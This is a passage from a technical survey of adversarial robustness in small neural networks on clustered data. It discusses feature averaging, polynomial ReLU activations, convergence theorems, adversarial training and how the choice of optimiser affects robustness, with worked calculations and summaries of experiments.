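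The certified radius may not be a true guarantee, because Emmanouilidis and colleagues only estimate how much the encoder stretches small changes, using a method called CLEVER. If that estimate is too low, the certified radius is too large. Their encoder is a version of CLIP that other researchers had already trained adversarially, and they fine-tuned it further to make its features more Gaussian, so much of the robustness may come from the encoder. The ten-class labels supply the separate means, but those means protect the image only to the extent that the encoder keeps small pixel changes small.

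## Replacing the ReLU with a higher power

Like cluster labels, a different activation function can prevent averaging. In their 2024 paper, Min and Vidal kept the binary labels but raised each neuron's ReLU output to a power p. With p = 3 and small initial weights, the neurons learn individual cluster centres, and the network withstands almost the largest perturbation that any classifier can.

### The pReLU network

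The network has two layers, no biases, and a trained outer weight v_r for each neuron:

f_p(x) = Σ_r v_r · ReLU(w_r·x)^p / ‖w_r‖^(p−1)

At p = 1 this is an ordinary ReLU network. Min and Vidal call the activation a polynomial ReLU, or pReLU. The abbreviation can also mean the older parametric ReLU, a different function that replaces the flat part of the ReLU below zero with a line of learned slope. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) uses the abbreviation in that sense.

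Since w·x is the product of the two lengths and the cosine of the angle between them, a neuron's output on an input of length 1 is

ReLU(w·x) · cos(w, x)^(p−1)

The extra factor reduces the response of a neuron that lies between clusters. With five clusters per class, the class average has a cosine of 0.45 with each centre. At p = 3 the factor is 0.45², or 0.2, so a neuron at the class average loses four fifths of its response to every centre, while a neuron that points at one centre keeps its full response to that centre.

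Dividing by ‖w‖^(p−1) means that doubling a weight vector still only doubles the neuron's output, so the earlier comparison of weight norms carries over. To reach a margin of 1 at all five centres of a class, a single averaged neuron needs the product of its two weights, |v|·‖w‖, to be 5^(p/2). Five separate neurons need products that add up to 5. The averaged neuron therefore needs a smaller total at p = 1 (2.2 against 5), the same total at p = 2, and a larger one at p = 3 (11.2 against 5).

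The output also grows like ‖x‖^p, so the scale of the data now matters. The formulas in this section use centres of length 1, but attack lengths are still on the √d scale.

### The nearest centre wins

Suppose the training set consists of the exact cluster centres and the weights are still tiny. Let c_j be the cosine between a positive neuron and the centre μ_j. The neuron then turns towards the vector

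Σ_j y_j · p · c_j^(p−1) · μ_j, summed over the clusters with c_j > 0

Under p = 1 every active centre of the neuron's class pulls with the same weight, which is why ReLU neurons turn towards the class average. For larger p, a centre pulls harder the closer the neuron already is to it. Take a neuron with a cosine of 0.6 to the centre for cats and 0.3 to the centre for frogs:

| Power p | Pull towards cats | Pull towards frogs | Ratio | Effect on the neuron |
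|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1:1 | Turns towards the average |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 2:1 | Keeps its balance between the two |
| 3 | 1.08 | 0.27 | 4:1 | Turns towards cats |

The neuron's own cosines have a ratio of 2:1, so only a pull with a larger ratio than that moves it towards cats. For any two centres of the neuron's class with positive cosines, the same calculation gives

d/dt ln(c₁/c₂) = p · (c₁^(p−2) − c₂^(p−2))

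If c₁ is larger than c₂, the right-hand side is negative at p = 1, zero at p = 2 and positive for every p above 2. A small lead therefore disappears in a ReLU network and grows in a pReLU network with p > 2. In the pReLU network, the class average is still a resting point, but only a neuron that starts exactly there stays there. Şimşek and colleagues found the same change at p = 2 for Hermite polynomials.

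For the cosine c with the nearest centre, Min and Vidal derive the inequality

dc/dt ≥ C · p · c^(p−1) · (1 − c²)

plus error terms for the noise and the size of the weights. In the noiseless case, one can take C = 1 − r^(p−2), where r is the ratio of the second-largest cosine within the class to the largest. C is zero at p = 2, so the argument needs p > 2. It also needs r to be below 1, which means that one centre must be the nearest. The cosine then keeps rising until it is close to 1. Centres of the opposite class only help, since they push the neuron away until it is inactive on them.

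The factor c^(p−1) slows the start of training in high dimensions. With d = 3,072 and five clusters per class, the largest of a random neuron's five cosines is typically about 0.02. If one centre dominates, the neuron takes about 1/(p(p−2)c^(p−2)) units of time to leave this region, which is 16 at p = 3, 280 at p = 4 and more than 200,000 at p = 6. A very high power is therefore impractical with random initial weights.

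The neuron's length hardly changes during the wait, because its growth rate is about c^p. For p = 3, the length less than doubles by the time the neuron's cosine reaches 0.99. The network's output therefore stays small while the neurons turn toward their final directions.

The network also needs more neurons than clusters. With five clusters per class, a random positive neuron has about a 19% chance of being nearest to any given positive centre, and a 3% chance of being inactive on all five. Five positive neurons, the number in Li and colleagues' simulation, would cover all five centres in only about 3% of runs, while 50 would miss a centre in about one run in 10,000. An uncovered cluster is a serious problem for a pReLU network because neurons that point at other centres are nearly orthogonal to it and receive almost no gradient from it.

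### Why robustness needs p ≥ 2

If training gives every cluster its own neuron, the network becomes the per-cluster pReLU classifier

F_p(x) = Σ_{j∈J₊} ReLU(μ_j·x)^p − Σ_{l∈J₋} ReLU(μ_l·x)^p

At p = 1 this is the plain per-cluster sum, which an attacker can exploit by raising all the negative projections a little at once. A higher power makes such small increases contribute less.

Consider an attacker at the centre of a positive cluster who lowers the projection onto that centre from 1 to 1 − a and raises s negative projections from 0 to b. The output reaches zero when (1 − a)^p = s·b^p, so b = (1 − a)/s^(1/p). The squared length of the perturbation is a² + s·b², or

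a² + (1 − a)² · s^(1−2/p)

The sign of the exponent 1 − 2/p determines whether spreading the attack over more clusters helps. When p < 2, the exponent is negative, so the perturbation gets shorter as the number of clusters s grows. When p = 2, s has no effect on the perturbation's length. When p > 2, each additional cluster makes the perturbation longer, so the attacker does best by using only one.

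Writing q for s^(1−2/p), the best choice of a is q/(1 + q), and the length on the √d scale is √(d·q/(1 + q)). For d = 3,072 this gives:

| Power p | One negative cluster | Two | Five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.2 | 32.0 | 22.6 |
| 1.5 | 39.2 | 36.9 | 33.7 |
| 2 | 39.2 | 39.2 | 39.2 |
| 3 | 39.2 | 41.4 | 44.0 |

From p = 2 on, the shortest attack has length √(d/2), the ceiling for any classifier on these data.

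Unequal increases don't help the attacker either. The proof in the 2024 paper uses the fact that for p ≥ 2, the p-th root of a sum of p-th powers is at most the square root of the sum of squares. To reach a tie, the p-th root of the sum of p-th powers of the increases in the negative projections must equal 1 − a, so the Euclidean length of the increases is at least 1 − a. The whole perturbation is therefore at least √(a² + (1 − a)²) long, which is never below 1/√2.

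For noisy inputs, Min and Vidal prove that the classifier withstands perturbations of radius (1 − δ/√2)·√(d/2) on all but a fraction 2(k + 1)·exp(−Cδ²d/(2k²α²)) of the examples, where C is a constant and α is the length of the noise relative to a centre. Because of the k² in the exponent, the guarantee is useful only when d is much larger than k². Their bound for the Bayes-optimal classifier doesn't need this condition.

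Raising the ReLU to a higher power does not make a network more robust if its neurons point at their class averages. If A and B are the outputs of the two neurons in the averaged network, A^p − B^p has the same sign as A − B, so the attack of length √(d/k) still works. Robustness therefore depends on whether training separates the clusters. At p = 2 the classifier F_p is robust, but the neurons do not tend to turn towards single centres during training, so a guarantee that training finds a robust network requires p > 2.

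### The convergence theorem

In 2024 Min and Vidal could prove only a local result about training. For p ≥ 3 and exact centres, a neuron at a certain small angle to its class average moves away from it, while a neuron equally close to a single centre moves closer. They conjectured that the whole network converges to F_p, up to a scale factor. In 2025 Min and Vidal proved this for gradient flow and every p > 2, under the following assumptions:

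- The loss is the squared error, ½(y − f(x))², and the training set has the same number N of examples from every cluster.
- The noise is short compared with the centres. Its relative length α is at most some small α₀, and both d and N are at least of order 1/α₀², ignoring logarithmic factors. N must also be much smaller than e^(1/α₀²).
- The initial weights are tiny, with a scale of order α₀^(8k), and balanced between the two layers.
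- Every neuron starts clearly nearest to one centre of its own class, or clearly more than 90° from all of them. Each centre has at least one neuron.

Theorem 1 then applies from about time ln(1/α₀) until at least about time α₀^(−min(p−2, 2)). During this period, the loss is at most of order α₀⁴, and the trained network differs from F_p by at most order α₀² on every input of length 1. The comparison needs no scale factor because the squared error keeps the outputs at the centres close to +1 and −1.

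The proof divides training into two phases. In the alignment phase, each neuron's cosine with its nearest centre rises to within order α₀² of 1. In the second phase, the neurons grow in norm. Let z be the sum of ‖w_r‖² over the neurons aligned with a particular centre, which is roughly the size of the network's output there. z grows at a rate proportional to z(1 − z), so it first grows exponentially and then levels off at 1. Each cluster has its own nearly independent equation of this form. Neurons that start more than 90° from every centre of their class stay negligibly small.

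The window closes because the proof can't rule out that noise from other clusters slowly turns a neuron away from its centre. This drift would lower the cosine at a rate of at most order α₀^min(p,4). The neuron can tolerate a drop of order α₀², and dividing this tolerance by the rate gives a window of order 1/α₀ at p = 3 and 1/α₀² from p = 4 on. This is only a lower bound, and the network may well stay robust for much longer.

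Corollary 1 uses the trained network's closeness to F_p to prove that the network withstands perturbations of length up to √(d/2) minus a term of order α₀^(2/p)·√d, on all but a fraction of about e^(−1/α₀²) of new examples. The exponent is 2/p because the output is the p-th power of a projection, so an error of α₀² in the output can correspond to a change of α₀^(2/p) in a projection that starts near zero. For centres of length 1 and α₀ = 0.1, the subtracted term is 0.22 at p = 3 and 0.32 at p = 4, before the unknown constant, compared with a maximum radius of 0.71. The guarantee therefore weakens as p grows, even though F_p becomes more similar to the nearest-cluster rule.

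One step in the proof of the corollary needs a small repair. It assumes that doubling an input doubles the network's output, but doubling the input to a pReLU network multiplies its output by 2^p. An error of ν on inputs of length 1 can therefore become 3^p·ν, rather than 3ν, on inputs of length up to 3. The proof then takes the p-th root, which gives 3ν^(1/p). Subtracting this from the proof's margin of 4√2·ν^(1/p), or about 5.7ν^(1/p), leaves more than the √2·ν^(1/p) needed in the last steps, so the stated radius still holds.

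### Random initial weights and other gaps

Min and Vidal consider the assumption about starting directions the hardest to remove. The theorem requires a gap between each neuron and the nearest border where two centres are equally near, and this gap must not shrink as the dimension d grows. Random directions have cosines of only about 1/√d with all the centres, so nearly all neurons start close to such a border. Which centre attracts a neuron then depends on the noise in the training examples. Min and Vidal call this a "burn-in" phase, after which their theorem could apply. They can't yet analyse this phase because it is hard to track which examples activate which neurons while the neurons are still turning.

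Their experiments suggest that this is a gap in the proof, not in the method. They trained two pReLU networks with p = 3 and α = 0.1 on 5,000 examples from ten clusters, five per class, in 1,000 dimensions. One network started from random weights. For the other, they moved each neuron's initial weights 5% of the way towards a randomly chosen cluster centre. Both converged to F_3 within a few hundred steps of gradient descent, though the network with random initial weights took longer to align.

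The required initial scale is also much smaller than those used in practice. For ten clusters and α₀ = 0.1, α₀^(8k) is 10⁻⁸⁰, which is too small to represent in the single-precision format that networks commonly use. The experiment above used an initial scale of 10⁻⁷.

For the logistic loss, the alignment phase would be the same, because the two losses have the same gradient at an output of zero, up to a constant factor. The growth phase would differ. Under the closely related exponential loss, z grows at a rate of z·e^(−z) and never levels off, which makes it harder to control how far the clusters drift apart. The upper limit on N comes from the proof, which needs every example of a cluster to activate the neurons that align with it. A very large sample would contain a few outliers that don't, but the authors expect them to have little effect.

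The low noise is a more important difference from the averaging theorem of Li and colleagues, in which the noise vectors are as long as the centres. So the two theorems don't compare the ReLU and the pReLU on the same data. The evidence for preferring the pReLU at a given noise level comes from experiments that train both.

### Tests on synthetic clusters

Min and Vidal also repeated their ten-cluster experiments with p = 3, keeping the data and initial scale the same. Training had led to the averaged network at p = 1, but at p = 3 the trained network was close to F_3 at every noise level they tried. The neurons that contributed most to the output each pointed at a single centre, and together they covered all ten. Under a PGD attack, this network was much more robust than the averaged one.

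With 20 clusters, the ReLU network became more fragile, while the pReLU network remained robust. This agrees with the calculated radii. For d = 1,000, the averaged network's radius falls from 10 to 7.1 when the number of clusters doubles, while √(d/2) stays at 22.4. The experiment is also one of the few tests of how robustness changes with the number of clusters.

Min and Vidal later tested whether the division by ‖w‖^(p−1) is necessary, using 20,000 examples from the 20 clusters on which the ReLU and tanh networks had been fragile. A network with plain cubes, v·ReLU(w·x)³, can represent the same functions as the pReLU network with p = 3, since the outer weights can absorb the missing factor. When the initial weights had a standard deviation of 0.01, both networks classified all their training examples correctly, but only the pReLU network became about as robust as the Bayes-optimal classifier.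 With a standard deviation of 0.5, neither network was robust.

Min and Vidal conclude that the way the weights describe a function affects which function training selects. One possible reason is the weight norm that each solution needs. Without the division, doubling both layers multiplies the output by 16 instead of 4, so a single large neuron can produce a large output with a relatively small weight norm. To reach a margin of 1 at five orthogonal centres, one averaged neuron with a plain cube needs only about two thirds of the squared weight norm of five separate neurons. With the division, it needs more than twice the squared norm of the separate neurons. Margin maximisation would then favour averaging for plain cubes and separate neurons for the pReLU. This explanation is only plausible, because the experiment measured robustness and not the directions of the neurons.

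### Tests on images

The 2024 paper also contains three experiments on images. In the first, networks with 500 hidden neurons learned to tell even digits from odd ones in MNIST. Min and Vidal subtracted the mean image and scaled every image to the same length, because the output depends on ‖x‖^p, which otherwise makes training unstable. Afterwards, two images of the same digit usually have a large positive cosine, and images of different digits have a small or negative one, so the digits roughly resemble the clusters in the theory. They trained the networks conventionally, with cross-entropy loss, the Adam optimiser and initial weights of standard size.

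Robust accuracy rose with p, and clean accuracy was slightly higher for p > 1 than for the ReLU. However, the neurons didn't learn individual digits. The stable rank of the hidden layer's outputs, which is roughly the number of directions in which they vary substantially, was much larger for the pReLU networks. Min and Vidal conjecture that these networks are more robust because they distinguish more patterns within each class, even if the patterns aren't whole digits.

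In the second experiment, the networks had to recognise all ten digits. The table gives the mean accuracy over five runs, in per cent. The sum norm limits the total change across all pixels.

| Attack | Radius | p = 1 | p = 2 | p = 3 | p = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 98.1 | 98.2 | 98.2 | 98.0 |
| Maximum norm | 0.05 | 51.2 | 84.4 | 89.2 | 91.3 |
| Maximum norm | 0.1 | 4.0 | 34.6 | 52.2 | 63.7 |
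| Euclidean | 1 | 30.1 | 64.0 | 72.6 | 77.5 |
| Euclidean | 2 | 0.7 | 10.1 | 16.5 | 23.9 |
| Sum norm | 5 | 50.0 | 74.4 | 78.0 | 80.7 |
| Sum norm | 10 | 9.8 | 29.4 | 35.4 | 40.2 |

Robustness improves a lot with almost no loss of clean accuracy, but feature averaging can't easily explain the improvement. The labels already separate the ten digits, so the networks had no merged classes to average, as Min and Vidal acknowledge. In most rows, the largest improvement also comes between p = 1 and p = 2, where the theory predicts no tendency towards single centres. A simpler explanation is that a power above 1 flattens the response of weakly active neurons, so an attacker gains less from many small changes, whatever the neurons have learned.

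The flat response may also make the attacks less effective. When p > 1, the gradient of F_p at a cluster centre is exactly zero with respect to every negative projection, although the shortest attack has to raise one of them. The gradient therefore gives an attack little information about the best direction at the start. Measurements on the synthetic data can be checked against the exact radius, but no such check exists for the digits, so the robust accuracies for higher p could be overestimates.

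The third experiment is closer to the theory. Min and Vidal used a ResNet-152, a deep image network trained on ImageNet, to turn the Caltech256 photographs into features, which form visible clusters by class. They merged the 256 classes into ten groups without regard to meaning and trained pReLU networks with 2,000 neurons to predict the group. As in Li and colleagues' tests on frozen features, they trained only the two-layer head on the merged labels. Clean accuracy and robustness both increased with p.

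Real clusters are rarely orthogonal, which limits how far the argument applies. If we ignore the opposite class, a positive neuron in the alignment phase performs gradient ascent on the same function, Σ_j c_j^p, that Şimşek and colleagues studied. With five clusters per class, their threshold implies that the class average attracts neurons again once the cosine between centres in the class exceeds 1/6 at p = 3, or 2/7 at p = 4. Subclasses more similar than this could need a higher power, which slows the start of training.

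### Deeper networks

Both papers use the pReLU only in two-layer networks. The fragile four-layer network in their comparison had ordinary ReLUs, so it doesn't show what the new activation would do in a deep network. Theory is little help so far, because *early alignment* results of the kind used here exist for two layers, and *Compressive Sensing* (2026), an introduction to that field and its links to deep learning, describes extending them to more layers as apparently "widely open".

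Stacking pReLU layers would also amplify differences in input length. With p = 3, making an input 10% longer increases the output of one layer by 33% and multiplies the output of three stacked layers by 1.1²⁷, or about 13. A deep pReLU network would probably have to rescale its activations between layers, which would change the training dynamics that the two-layer proof describes.

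## Adversarial training and the choice of optimiser

Cluster labels change what the network has to predict, and the pReLU changes the network itself. Adversarial training leaves both alone and changes the inputs. It repeats two steps:

1. For each training example, search for a perturbation ρ_i of length at most δ that raises the loss of the current network, usually with a PGD attack.
2. Take a gradient step on the perturbed examples, with their original labels.

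The loop approximately solves the problem

minimise over θ the average over i of max_{‖ρ_i‖ ≤ δ} ℓ(y_i·f(x_i + ρ_i))

The method needs no information about clusters, but it does require choosing a training radius δ. On clustered data, that choice determines whether the averaged network remains a good solution.

### Why a large enough radius rules out averaging

An averaged network for k = 10 clusters and d = 3,072 can be scaled so that its margin at every cluster centre is λ. The worst perturbation of length δ reduces this margin to λ(1 − δ/17.5), where 17.5 is √(d/k). If δ is below 17.5, the network can still fit the attacked examples by increasing λ. If δ is above 17.5, the attacked margin is negative and increasing λ raises the loss, so an averaged network can do no better than output zero everywhere.

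The averaged solution becomes unattractive slightly earlier. *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues, 2024) restates a theorem by Lyu and Zhu that extends the margin theorem to adversarial training. If the loss under attack goes to zero and rescaling the weights doesn't change the worst perturbations, gradient flow on a homogeneous network converges in direction to a KKT point of the problem of finding the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1 under attack. The table repeats the earlier comparison of weight sizes with this stricter requirement, again for noiseless centres and networks without biases.

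| Training radius | Attacked margin of the averaged network | Weight cost, averaged | Weight cost, one neuron per cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | λ | 4.5 | 10 |
| 10 | 0.43λ | 10.4 | 17.9 |
| 15 | 0.14λ | 31.0 | 29.7 |
| 20 | −0.14λ | impossible | 86 |
| 40 | −1.3λ | impossible | impossible |

Averaging is still favoured over separating the clusters up to a perturbation radius of about 14.8, so adversarial training with small perturbations does little to make the network separate them.

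The attacked inputs also contain a signal that clean inputs lack. At radius 20, the attack on a cat lowers its projection onto the cat centre from 55.4 to 49.1, lowers its projections onto the other four animal centres from 0 to −6.3, and raises its projections onto the vehicle centres to 6.3. A gradient step on this input moves an active animal neuron towards cats and slightly away from frogs and horses, whereas on clean data only vehicle inputs could push an animal neuron away from a cluster.

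If a neuron is active on all the attacked examples, these small pushes together outweigh each cluster's pull towards its own centre, and the neuron's responses to all five animals shrink together. Any difference between its responses to cats and frogs remains, so it grows relative to the responses themselves. Once the response to attacked frogs falls below zero, the frogs stop pulling the neuron towards them, while the cats keep pushing it away from the frogs. This is only a sketch, since the attack changes as the network does, but it suggests how binary labels could still lead to separate clusters.

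### The experiment on ten clusters

Li and colleagues tried adversarial training on their synthetic data but proved no theorem about it. They used the settings of their main simulation, but with 50 neurons per class instead of five, because adversarial training works best in a wider network. Of the training radii they tried, 40 gave the most robust network, and they also show results for 20.

The neurons tended to separate the clusters, though less clearly than with cluster labels. Adversarial training made the network considerably more robust than ordinary training on binary labels did, but slightly less robust than training on cluster labels did.

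One reason to interpret the partial separation cautiously is that the neurons may not have had time to finish separating. The factor 1/m in the network's output makes each training step a tenth as effective with 50 neurons per class as with five, so even clean training would bring this network only as far in 100 steps as it brings the narrow one in ten.

The other is the measurement, which compares the cluster centres with ten combined weight vectors, one per cluster label. If Li and colleagues formed these vectors by averaging fixed groups of ten neurons, much as they averaged groups of three in their ResNet-18 test, each group would usually contain neurons for several clusters. The matrix of cosines between the vectors and the centres would then be uneven but far from diagonal, even if every neuron pointed at exactly one centre.

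The best training radius, 40, is just above 39.2, the limit for any classifier on these data, so no network could withstand every attack of that length on new examples. The training task was probably easier than that, because PGD doesn't always find the worst perturbation. A radius of 20 is too small, since a plain sum of per-cluster neurons already withstands perturbations of length 22.6. The optimum could therefore reasonably lie near the limit, but with results for only two radii, the close match may be a coincidence.

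The trained network's robust radius may be much smaller than 40. If the comparison network combined its ten outputs by adding and subtracting logits, as in the main experiments, its robust radius should be about 22.6. The adversarially trained network, which did slightly worse, would then still be far from the limit.

### A theory with strong and weak features

Binghui Li, who co-wrote the feature-averaging paper, has also worked on a theory of adversarial training for a different kind of data. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (Li and Li, 2025) divides each input into patches, like small squares of an image. Each class has a robust feature vector u and a non-robust feature vector v, and all these vectors are orthogonal. A patch contains either αu or βv, plus noise, where α and β set the strength of the features. The robust feature is strong but appears in few patches,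 like the ears of a cat. The non-robust feature appears in many patches but is about as weak as the noise, like fur texture that blends into the background.

The attacker may change every coordinate by up to ε, which is about the strength β of the weak feature v. This is enough to remove v from every patch and insert another class's weak feature, but not enough to remove u. A network that relies on u and one that relies on v therefore both classify clean inputs almost perfectly, but only the first is robust.

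The network is a two-layer convolutional one, which applies the same filters to every patch, and its activation is a smoothed ReLU that behaves like a cube near zero. If a filter has learned the robust feature with strength A and the non-robust one with strength B, clean training initially increases them at rates proportional to

A² · (sum of α³ over the robust patches) and B² · (sum of β³ over the non-robust patches)

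Li and Li assume that the second sum is much larger. B then grows first, so the network fits the training data with the weak feature and the gradient shrinks before A has grown. They prove that the trained network has nearly perfect clean accuracy and almost no robust accuracy.

Adversarial training begins in much the same way because the first perturbations are weak. The attack in the theorem is a single gradient step on the input, and a network that has learned little produces small input gradients. Once B is large, the attack removes the weak feature from the training inputs completely, and B stops growing. The attack weakens the strong feature but cannot remove it, so A continues to grow and eventually dominates. The trained network then classifies nearly all new inputs correctly under every allowed perturbation.

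A small simulation followed this sequence. Each input had one robust patch with α = 2 and fifteen non-robust patches with β = 1, so the two sums of cubes were 8 and 15. With ε = 1.2, the attacker could cancel the non-robust feature but had to leave at least 0.8 of the robust one. For about 150 of the 1,000 epochs, adversarial training produced perfect clean accuracy and zero robust accuracy. After that, the network began to learn the robust feature and its robust accuracy rose.

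For real images, Li and Li had to construct the two kinds of features by altering images until a network's internal representation of them matched that of a target image. This produced a "non-robust" version of each dataset when the network had standard training and a "robust" version when it was adversarially trained. They then tracked how well new networks classified both versions during training, using a ResNet-18 for MNIST and a larger residual network for CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. On all three datasets, standard training mainly improved accuracy on the non-robust version, while adversarial training limited that improvement and raised accuracy on the robust version.

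The result agrees with the theory, but it follows partly from how the "non-robust" images were constructed. They preserve whatever a network with standard training responds to, so another such network is likely to classify them well.

Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li proposed the forerunner of this theory, the principle of feature purification, to explain how adversarial training works. They studied two-class problems with sparse coding data, in which each input combines a few features from a large collection.

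Neither theory directly explains what happened on the ten clusters. In the patch model, standard training picks the wrong one of two features, whereas on clustered data it merges several equally strong ones. The cubic activation also matters, because a cube can separate the clusters without any attack. In both settings, a solution that works on clean inputs stops working on attacked ones, and training then has to find another. The proof doesn't cover multi-step attacks such as PGD, or deeper networks.

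### The optimiser also affects adversarial training

Many different networks can withstand every attack on their training examples, but some of them may still fail against attacks on new examples. The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, partly determines which of these networks training produces.

Tsilivis and colleagues worked this out for linear classifiers trained by steepest descent, a family of methods that each measure the size of a weight change in their own norm. Gradient descent uses the Euclidean norm. Coordinate descent changes only the weight with the largest gradient and uses the sum norm. Sign descent changes all weights by the same amount and uses the maximum norm. If some linear classifier withstands all the attacks on the training set, each method converges to the one that does so with the smallest weights in its own norm.

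An equivalent way to state the result is that training minimises

(size of w in the optimiser's norm) + c · (size of w in the attack's dual norm)

among classifiers that fit the clean data with a margin of at least 1. The number c grows with the attack radius. The dual norm measures how much an attack can change w·x. For Euclidean attacks it is again the Euclidean norm, so attacks don't change which linear classifier gradient descent prefers. This agrees with an earlier result that Li and Li cite, and it is one reason they needed a nonlinear network to explain the benefit of adversarial training.

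For attacks in the maximum norm, the dual is the sum norm, and gradient descent's implicit bias doesn't match the attack. In one simulation, gradient descent and coordinate descent generalised about equally well without attacks. With attacks and few training examples, robust accuracy fell from training to test data by over 20 percentage points more for gradient descent than for coordinate descent. Coordinate descent can lose this advantage if the labels depend on many coordinates but each input has only a few nonzero ones. At the largest attack radius that any linear classifier withstands on the training set, all the methods converge to the same classifier.

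The theorem doesn't cover ReLU networks, so Tsilivis and colleagues compared gradient descent with sign descent experimentally. In two-layer networks trained to distinguish handwritten twos from sevens, the choice made little difference under clean training. Under adversarial training with a maximum-norm radius of 0.2, both methods reached 100% robust accuracy on the training set, but sign descent was 4.11 percentage points better on test images, averaged over three runs. In convolutional networks gradient descent did better, and the difference grew with larger radii and smaller training sets. The experiments therefore don't show that either optimiser is better in general, and they didn't measure whether the neurons averaged features.

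### Adam and gradient descent on three clusters

Most practitioners now train networks with Adam, which divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradient. Without its running averages, Adam is sign descent. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared Adam with gradient descent on clean data that contain a small version of the averaging problem.

The data have one negative cluster and two positive ones. In a typical setting, the negative cluster is centred at (−0.375, 0) and the positive ones at (0.225, 0.3) and (0.225, −0.3), so the average of the two positive centres lies on the horizontal axis. The two-layer ReLU network has no biases and a fixed second layer, as in the averaging theorem. For the proofs, Vasudeva and colleagues assume unlimited data and replace the logistic loss with −y·f(x), which gives every example the same weight throughout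 training.

They prove that gradient flow turns every positive neuron towards (1, 0) and every negative one towards (−1, 0). These are the directions of the class averages, so this is feature averaging, although they call it a bias towards simple solutions. Under sign descent, the positive neurons split into two groups, one pointing along (1, 1) and the other along (1, −1), each towards one of the positive clusters.

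Gradient descent and sign descent can move the same neuron in different directions. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 and a positive neuron points 10° above the horizontal axis. The neuron is active on slightly more examples from the upper cluster than from the lower one, so the negative gradient points about 5° above the axis. Gradient descent steps in that direction, which turns the neuron towards the average. Sign descent uses only the signs of the two components, which are both positive, so it steps equally along each axis, at 45°.

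Without noise, the optimisers differ less. For the same three centres, gradient descent leaves about 30% of the positive neurons pointing at a single cluster, because they start inactive on the other one. Under sign descent or Adam with long running averages, about 59% end up closer to one cluster than to the other. As with the orthogonal clusters, noise helps gradient descent average features.

Vasudeva and colleagues point out that, in a separable version of their data, the straight and bent boundaries are both KKT points of each method's margin problem, so margin theory couldn't have predicted the difference.

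The choice of optimiser has a small effect on clean accuracy. With 5,000 examples and the ordinary logistic loss, Adam was 0.32 percentage points more accurate than gradient descent, and 0.595 points more accurate when the clusters were closer together. Training on small batches made Adam's decision boundary less bent.

Vasudeva and colleagues didn't measure robustness to adversarial perturbations, but the geometry of their solutions gives the distances from each centre to the decision boundary:

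| Decision boundary | Distance from a positive centre | Distance from the negative centre |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent: x₁ = 0 | 0.225 | 0.375 |
| Sign descent: 3x₁ + \|x₂\| = 0 | 0.308 | 0.356 |
| Best possible: 2x₁ + \|x₂\| = 0 | 0.335 | 0.335 |

At the more vulnerable centres, an attack on the sign-descent network has to be 37% longer. However, the theorem for sign descent requires a lot of noise. Even at the lowest noise level it allows, the straight boundary misclassifies 8% of clean inputs, so neither network's robust accuracy is near 100% at any radius.

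Their experiments on real data test a different kind of robustness, to misleading cues that stop matching the label. In one experiment, every handwritten 0 had a red patch in the corner, and every 1 or 2 had a green patch. When the colours were swapped in the test images, the network trained with Adam was 86% accurate, compared with 66.6% for stochastic gradient descent. Adam also did better on four standard datasets with misleading cues. For the least accurate group of examples, its advantage was large on two text datasets (67% against 54%, and 70% against 44%) but within the variation between runs on two image datasets. These results provide little evidence about adversarial examples, because a network that ignores a coloured patch can still be easy to fool with a perturbation designed for that purpose.

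The theorem also depends on where the clusters lie. The two positive centres are on opposite sides of a coordinate axis, and taking signs exaggerates that difference. If the five orthogonal centres of a class instead each lay along their own axis, sign descent would move a neuron that is active on the whole class equally far towards all five, which is again averaging. If the centres have random orientations in a high-dimensional space, a sign step has a cosine of about 0.36 with each of the five, compared with 0.45 for a gradient step. The sign step is noisier but favours no cluster, so the three-cluster result gives little reason to expect that Adam would prevent averaging on orthogonal clusters.

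## How feature averaging compares with other explanations of adversarial examples

Most explanations of adversarial examples come from experiments on images, where nobody knows how robust a classifier could be. On the clustered data, we can work out what each explanation implies and compare it with the exact results. With d = 3,072 and five clusters per class, the averaged network fails at a perturbation length of 17.5, and no accurate classifier withstands perturbations longer than 39.2.

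### Local linearity

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed adversarial examples to the nearly linear behaviour of neural networks. If an attacker changes every coordinate of an input by ε, each in the direction that pushes the output towards the wrong class, a linear classifier's output changes by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. That sum grows with the number of coordinates, so many tiny changes can have a large effect. In their test on handwritten 3s and 7s, such an attack raised a linear classifier's error from 1.6% to 99%.

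The attack on the averaged network also adds up many small changes, but over k clusters instead of d coordinates. Raising the dimension alone doesn't help the attacker, because the signal grows with the dimension. If the centres have random orientations, an attacker who can change each coordinate by at most ε needs an ε of about 1.25/√k to bring an input at a cluster centre to a tie, whatever the dimension. For ten clusters this is 0.40, compared with 0.89 for the nearest-cluster rule. The ratio is 2.2, the same as for Euclidean attacks.

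Other theorists found adversarial examples in untrained networks with random weights, which are also approximately linear. The decision boundary of a random linear function is typically only 1.4 away from an input of length 78. On the clustered data, training therefore removes most of the fragility of random weights, but the decision boundary is still less than half as far from the inputs as it could be.

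Goodfellow and colleagues suspected that networks are too linear because their designers choose activations that are easy to train, such as the ReLU. They also pointed out that a network with a hidden layer can represent a robust function, though standard training may not find it. Feature averaging is a proven example of training failing to find a robust function that the network can represent. The thresholded per-cluster network also uses ReLUs, so the activation alone doesn't make the trained network linear in the direction of the attack. The trained network is linear in that direction because training points all the neurons of a class the same way.

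Real networks look less linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) follows the straight line from an image to its attacked version and finds that it crosses many linear pieces of the network, more than a line in a random direction. This contradicts the strict linear explanation but is weaker evidence against averaging. In the averaged network, the attack changes a neuron's response about 40 times as much as a random step of the same length, so it should also switch more neurons on or off. The number of pieces also doesn't show how much the slope changes between them.

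### Non-robust features

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) trace adversarial examples to the data. They use "feature" more broadly than the feature-averaging papers do, to mean any function of the input, scaled to mean 0 and variance 1. A feature is useful if its product with the label is positive on average, and robust if this average stays positive when an attacker perturbs every example. They argue that images contain many useful but non-robust features, and that training for accuracy alone does not distinguish these from robust ones.

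The table applies these definitions to the clustered data. It gives the average product with the label under attacks of three lengths.

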